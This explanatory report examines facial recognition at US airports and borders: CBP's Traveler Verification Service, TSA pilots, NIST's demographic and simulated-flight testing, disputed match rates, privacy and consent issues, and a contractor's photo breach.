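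NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with tables last updated in March 2025, describes likely causes of demographic effects. False negatives depend heavily on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur mainly because two faces are similar, so better photos do not solve the problem. False positives can be more common in one group if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

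Better cameras and lighting reduce false negatives. To reduce false positives, Grother and colleagues suggested in 2019 that developers try more diverse training photos, features that can tell even twins apart, or a combination of face and iris recognition. An agency can also raise the threshold, but this increases false negatives for everyone. In 2026, Grother advised monitoring false positives in actual use, finding out which groups they affect, and either avoiding algorithms with large differences between groups or pressing the developer to fix them.

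NIST now makes that choice easier. Its page compares false positive rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and lists the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest for each one-to-one algorithm. In 2019, NIST said it would start reporting results in a way that pushed developers towards equal rates.

It is unclear whether this has worked. For the best algorithms, the gap in false negatives has very probably narrowed in percentage points, because they now miss so few people. There is no comparable reason to expect narrower gaps in false positives, and Grother's slides chart years of falling miss rates but no such trend for demographic effects. Romine's July claim that the effects were diminishing therefore remains unproven for false positives, where the differences are largest.

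## Face matching at airports and borders

Congress first asked for a system to track foreign nationals' arrivals and departures in 1996, and later laws required the system to use biometrics. Departures were harder to track than arrivals because American airports have no passport control for departing passengers, and international and domestic passengers share terminals.

Wagner's written statement in the U.S. Congress transcript describes years of failed attempts to collect biometrics from departing visitors. From 2004 to 2007, DHS put fingerprint kiosks in airports, but visitors had to find them on their own. In 2008 it proposed that airlines collect the biometrics, and most commenters objected to the cost and the practical difficulties. After two more pilots in 2009, DHS concluded that taking fingerprints with handheld devices would require too many staff. CBP took over the job in 2013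 and chose facial recognition, because passengers already show a passport at the gate and the government already has their photos.

### The Traveler Verification Service

The result was the Traveler Verification Service (TVS). By law, airlines must send CBP the passport details of everyone on an international flight. CBP uses this list to assemble a gallery of passport photos, visa photos and pictures taken at earlier border crossings for that flight. At the gate, a camera photographs each passenger and sends the encrypted image to CBP's servers, where software searches the gallery for a match. The servers send the camera a yes or no and a code number. Wagner said the whole check took two to three seconds.

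A passenger who does not match shows a passport to the airline's staff or a CBP officer, as everyone did before face matching. Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked whether these people were detained or told to step aside. Wagner said no: "They just show their passport."

*Measurement of Performance in Biometric Exit* (Grother, 2020) adds that the matching software came from NEC and that a gallery held thousands of photos of hundreds of people. CBP included photos from foreign travellers' earlier trips but used only passport photos for American citizens. Citizens were likely to be harder to match because the software had fewer photos of them.

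CBP deleted citizens' photos within 12 hours and kept them that long only in case the system crashed. It had shortened the period after talks with Thompson. It kept foreign nationals' photos for up to two weeks, partly to check the software for bias. It also sent those photos to IDENT, a DHS biometric database, for future law enforcement use. Airlines had to delete their copies immediately.

Wagner also argued that face matching improved security. By June 2019, it had helped CBP find six impostors at airports and 138 at land crossings. These are successes, but he did not say how many travellers CBP had checked or how many of the impostors an officer would have caught by eye, so the numbers cannot show how much better the software was than the old passport check.

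### TSA's pilots

TSA had tested Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Verification Service with volunteers in New York in 2017 and Los Angeles in 2018. In July 2019, it was running a pilot in Atlanta's international terminal, where Delta passengers could use face matching at check-in, bag drop, the security checkpoint and the gate. At the checkpoint, an officer asked passengers whether they wanted to take part. TSA received only the result of the match and did not keep the photo.

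Gould's next plan was a one-to-one check in Las Vegas for members of PreCheck, TSA's programme for pre-vetted travellers. A machine would read the passenger's identity document and compare the photo on it with a live one. The check would not involve CBP, and Gould said no information would leave the checkpoint.

The one-to-one design is better for privacy because it needs no gallery. It also requires an impostor to resemble one particular person, whereas a one-to-many system can let through an impostor who resembles anyone in the gallery. However, passengers still have to carry a document, which airlines hoped to make unnecessary.

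TSA later adopted the one-to-one check. By 2024 it had document readers with cameras at more than 80 airports and planned to install them at over 400.

### The 98 percent and the 10 percent

Wagner said in his written statement that CBP's match rate was more than 97 percent. Clarke cited the 98 or 99 percent that CBP was giving elsewhere and objected that it left out everyone the camera had failed to photograph properly. She said recent tests by DHS's own Science and Technology Directorate had found an error rate of around 10 percent when these failures were included.

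Wagner did not dispute the 10 percent, but explained that CBP's figure measured how often the software matched a photo of sufficient quality. CBP tracked failed photos separately, he said, so it could fix the cameras and lighting. Clarke called the match rate "a bogus statistic".

That was too harsh, because an engineer needs both numbers: bad photos and bad matches have different fixes. But a passenger cares only whether the gate opens, and Clarke's number was the right one for measuring that. CBP had been advertising the number that made its system look better. Clarke did not identify the tests behind her 10 percent figure, so it may not describe TVS itself.

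A 2007 law set a target of verifying 97 percent of travellers' exits. The match rate alone would meet this target, but a system that failed with 10 percent of passengers would fall well short of it.

### What CBP knew about demographic effects

Lou Correa, a California Democrat, asked whether the technology placed an undue burden on travellers of any race, gender or nationality. Wagner said no, explaining that CBP had reviewed its data and seen no significant error rates tied to a particular group, and that it had brought in NIST to make sure.

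He later told Jackson Lee and Demings that CBP might be doing better than published studies suggested because its passengers stood still in front of a camera and the stored photos were clear portraits. That is a good reason to expect fewer false negatives, but better photos do little to prevent false positives.

CBP's data was also much better suited to finding false negatives than false positives. Wagner said in his written statement that the agency had not detected significant variation in *match rates*. But if TVS mistakes one passenger for another on the same flight, it records the error as a successful match. CBP could look for people who seemed to have boarded twice, but Wagner did not mention any such check.

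Romine wrote in his statement that, besides advising on image quality and thresholds, NIST was analysing how demographics affected TVS and would recommend algorithms and ways to build the gallery. Wagner expected NIST to examine CBP's data closely over the summer and autumn.

The most direct test of Wagner's answer to Correa would have been to run the operational algorithm on the actual images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) reported that a 2019 plan to do this had been "derailed for several reasons, including the COVID pandemic". In July 2021, two years after Wagner's answer, NIST published a simulation instead.

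### NIST's simulated flights

DHS had given NIST photos of travellers entering and leaving the country. Grother and colleagues used the entry photos to build 567 galleries, each representing a flight with 420 passengers, about the load of a large long-haul jet. They then searched every gallery for matches to roughly 130,000 exit photos. At most 420 of the people in those photos belonged in any one gallery, so the rest should not have matched.

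Everyone in a gallery had travel documents from the same region. This simulated a flight to Japan or Nigeria, and it made the test harder because people from the same region are more likely to resemble each other. NIST set each threshold so that 1 in 3,333 searches for people not in the gallery would produce a false positive.

The best algorithm, from VisionLabs, missed 0.13 percent of passengers when the gallery held one photo of each, and 428 of the 567 flights boarded without a miss. With about six photos per person, it missed 0.02 percent, and 545 flights boarded without a miss.

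NEC-3, which CBP had said in February 2020 it would adopt, missed 1.29 percent of passengers with one photo of each and 0.99 percent with several, or four to five people per flight. An NEC prototype submitted four months before NEC-3 missed 18.85 percent with one photo, or 79 people per flight.

The table shows what three error rates would mean on a flight of 420.

| Passengers the system fails to match | Number on a flight of 420 | Basis for the rate |
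|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 2 | Seven algorithms from 2020 and 2021 did at least this well in NIST's simulation with one stored photo per person |
| 2 percent | 8 | CBP's claim of a 98 percent match rate, counting only good photos |
| 10 percent | 42 | The DHS tests that Clarke cited, including failed photos |

Two manual passport checks would hardly slow boarding, but 42 would take up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Some of those 42 passengers could be matched on a second try.

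NIST also tried galleries of 42,000 people, to represent a checkpoint where travellers are compared with everyone due to fly from an airport within a few hours. Miss rates were often about three times as high as for a single flight, but the best algorithm missed only 0.43 percent, and NEC-3 missed 1.78 percent.

### Demographic results in the simulation

False negative rates were similar for flights to different regions. Many algorithms failed to match women slightly more often than men, typically by about one extra passenger per flight, but the more accurate algorithms showed little or no difference.

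False positive rates again varied more between groups than false negative rates. Most algorithms produced two or three times as many false positives for women as for men, and rates for Asian women were commonly about ten times those for European men. A Canon algorithm's rates varied by a factor of 30 between groups. Grother and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, an algorithm would produce one or two false positives per flight among Asian women.

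NEC-3 did much better, mostly producing between 2 and 7 false positives per 10,000 searches regardless of the passengers' sex or region. These rates make Wagner's reassurance to Correa plausible for the software CBP planned to use, but not for the version CBP was running in July 2019.

A false positive at the gate can also cause trouble for someone else. If TVS mistakes one passenger for another, the second may reach the camera and find that they are already recorded as on board. Airline staff can correct the error, but it will happen more often to people in groups with high false positive rates.

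### The missing cameras

NIST's simulation used existing photos, so it could not count passengers whom the cameras had failed to capture. NIST also did not know which cameras had produced the images. The simulation therefore tested the face matching behind CBP's 98 percent figure, but not the photo capture that Clarke's objection concerned.

A member of the NIST team observed face matching in use during visits to airports in June 2019. Some cameras would not take a picture until the passenger moved away and came back. Children stood on tiptoe to reach a camera mounted more than five feet up. Airline staff sent some people straight to the manual check. In one case, a camera photographed staff standing near the gate, and the software matched them to a passenger.

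In 2020, Grother set out which tests could answer which questions. Running algorithms on stored photos is cheap and repeatable, but it does not measure failed captures. Laboratory trials with volunteers can compare cameras, but they are expensive with large numbers of people. Only observation at real gates shows how many passengers get through, and even there an impostor may go unnoticed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2020 that CBP's system had exceeded its accuracy goals in operational testing. It had missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of travellers, because airlines did not consistently photograph everybody. Clarke had been right that the weakness lay in getting usable photos, a problem better algorithms would do little to fix.

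### Photographing citizens

Thompson's main legal complaint was that Congress had ordered a system for tracking foreigners and CBP was using it on Americans too. He told Wagner that CBP had taken its "own initiative" and asked for the written policy.

Wagner agreed that citizens were outside the entry-exit mandate. But he argued that someone at the gate had to establish who was a citizen, and that CBP could rely on its older power to examine evidence of citizenship from anyone crossing the border. In his view, the software automated an existing passport check, and Rogers accepted this.

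An officer may certainly compare a citizen's face with a passport photo, so the argument is reasonable up to a point. But the power to inspect a document does not clearly allow the government to collect a new image of its holder and send it to a central system, even if the image is kept for only 12 hours. CBP's strongest point was that citizens could refuse.

Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, asked why DHS was preparing an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Wagner promised that CBP would also publish proposed rules for comment. DHS did so in November 2020 and issued a final rule in October 2025.

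That rule, in force since 26 December 2025, gave the programme a much firmer basis by allowing CBP to photograph all foreign nationals when they enter or leave the country by air, land or sea. It removed the exemptions for children under 14, people over 79 and most Canadians. Citizens can still decline and have their passports checked by hand.

### Notice and the right to refuse

This makes it important that people know they can refuse. Wagner said CBP informs travellers through signs, spoken announcements and information sheets, but conceded that it could explain the right to refuse better. Gould said that TSA had put up signs in English and Spanish after criticism at the June hearing, and that over 99 percent of travellers in Atlanta had chosen face matching.

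The 99 percent figure means that few passengers objected strongly enough to say no, but those who agreed may not have understood what would happen to their photos or felt free to hold up a queue. TSA's officers in Atlanta at least asked each passenger, whereas passengers at CBP's boarding gates who wanted to opt out had to tell the airline's staff themselves.

GAO found in 2020 that CBP's notices were not always current or posted where it used the technology. GAO also found that CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners, so CBP had little basis for assuring travellers that the airlines were deleting their photos.

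Al Green, a Texas Democrat, worried that cameras would capture people who had not consented, such as a friend accompanying a traveller to the bag drop. Gould replied that the camera was only about two feet away and captured only the person who stepped up to it. That may have been true of TSA's equipment, but a boarding camera accidentally captured gate staff.

In May 2025, senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would restrict TSA's use of facial recognition and guarantee travellers the right to refuse it.

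### The contractor breach

The stolen photos came from a test of cameras on vehicles at the Mexican border, not from TVS at airports. Wagner told Thompson that a subcontractor had violated its contract by copying the images from the camera to its own network, which hackers then broke into. CBP's network was not breached.

Xochitl Torres Small, a New Mexico Democrat whose constituents used these crossings, asked what CBP had done to supervise the company. Wagner admitted that because the pilot was a separate system, it lacked the controls on CBP's main network, such as a block on portable drives, and said CBP was adding them. Torres Small replied that the agency needed to get this right during the pilot.

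Clay Higgins asked how CBP had learned of the theft. As Wagner recalled, after "a significant amount of time" CBP had asked the company whether its data was involved, and the company had said yes. He could not give the dates. The answer was awkward because he had just told Correa that contractors were supposed to report a breach almost immediately.

The DHS inspector general found in September 2020 that the breach had exposed about 184,000 images of travellers, and that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web. The inspector general blamed CBP as well as the subcontractor, because the agency's security practices had been inadequate to prevent the copying. CBP's promise to delete photos within hours does not protect travellers whose photos a contractor has already copied.

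### Who decides that a system is good enough

Demings asked about minimum standards, an issue underlying several of these disputes because CBP and TSA each decided for itself when a system was ready. Gould told her, however, that TSA would not deploy the technology if it failed to improve security.

The 97 percent target in the 2007 law is the closest thing to an outside standard, but it does not limit false matches. An agency could reach it by lowering the threshold until almost everyone matched, including people who should not.

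The right threshold depends on what the gate is for. A fairly low one is enough if the gate only records departures, but could let a stowaway board if the gate also replaces the boarding pass. Grother and colleagues gave 1 in 10,000 as a conventional false positive rate for controlling access, three times stricter than the rate in their own simulation, and treated the choice as a matter of policy. They also warned that many algorithms could produce 100 times more false positives for elderly women from certain countries.
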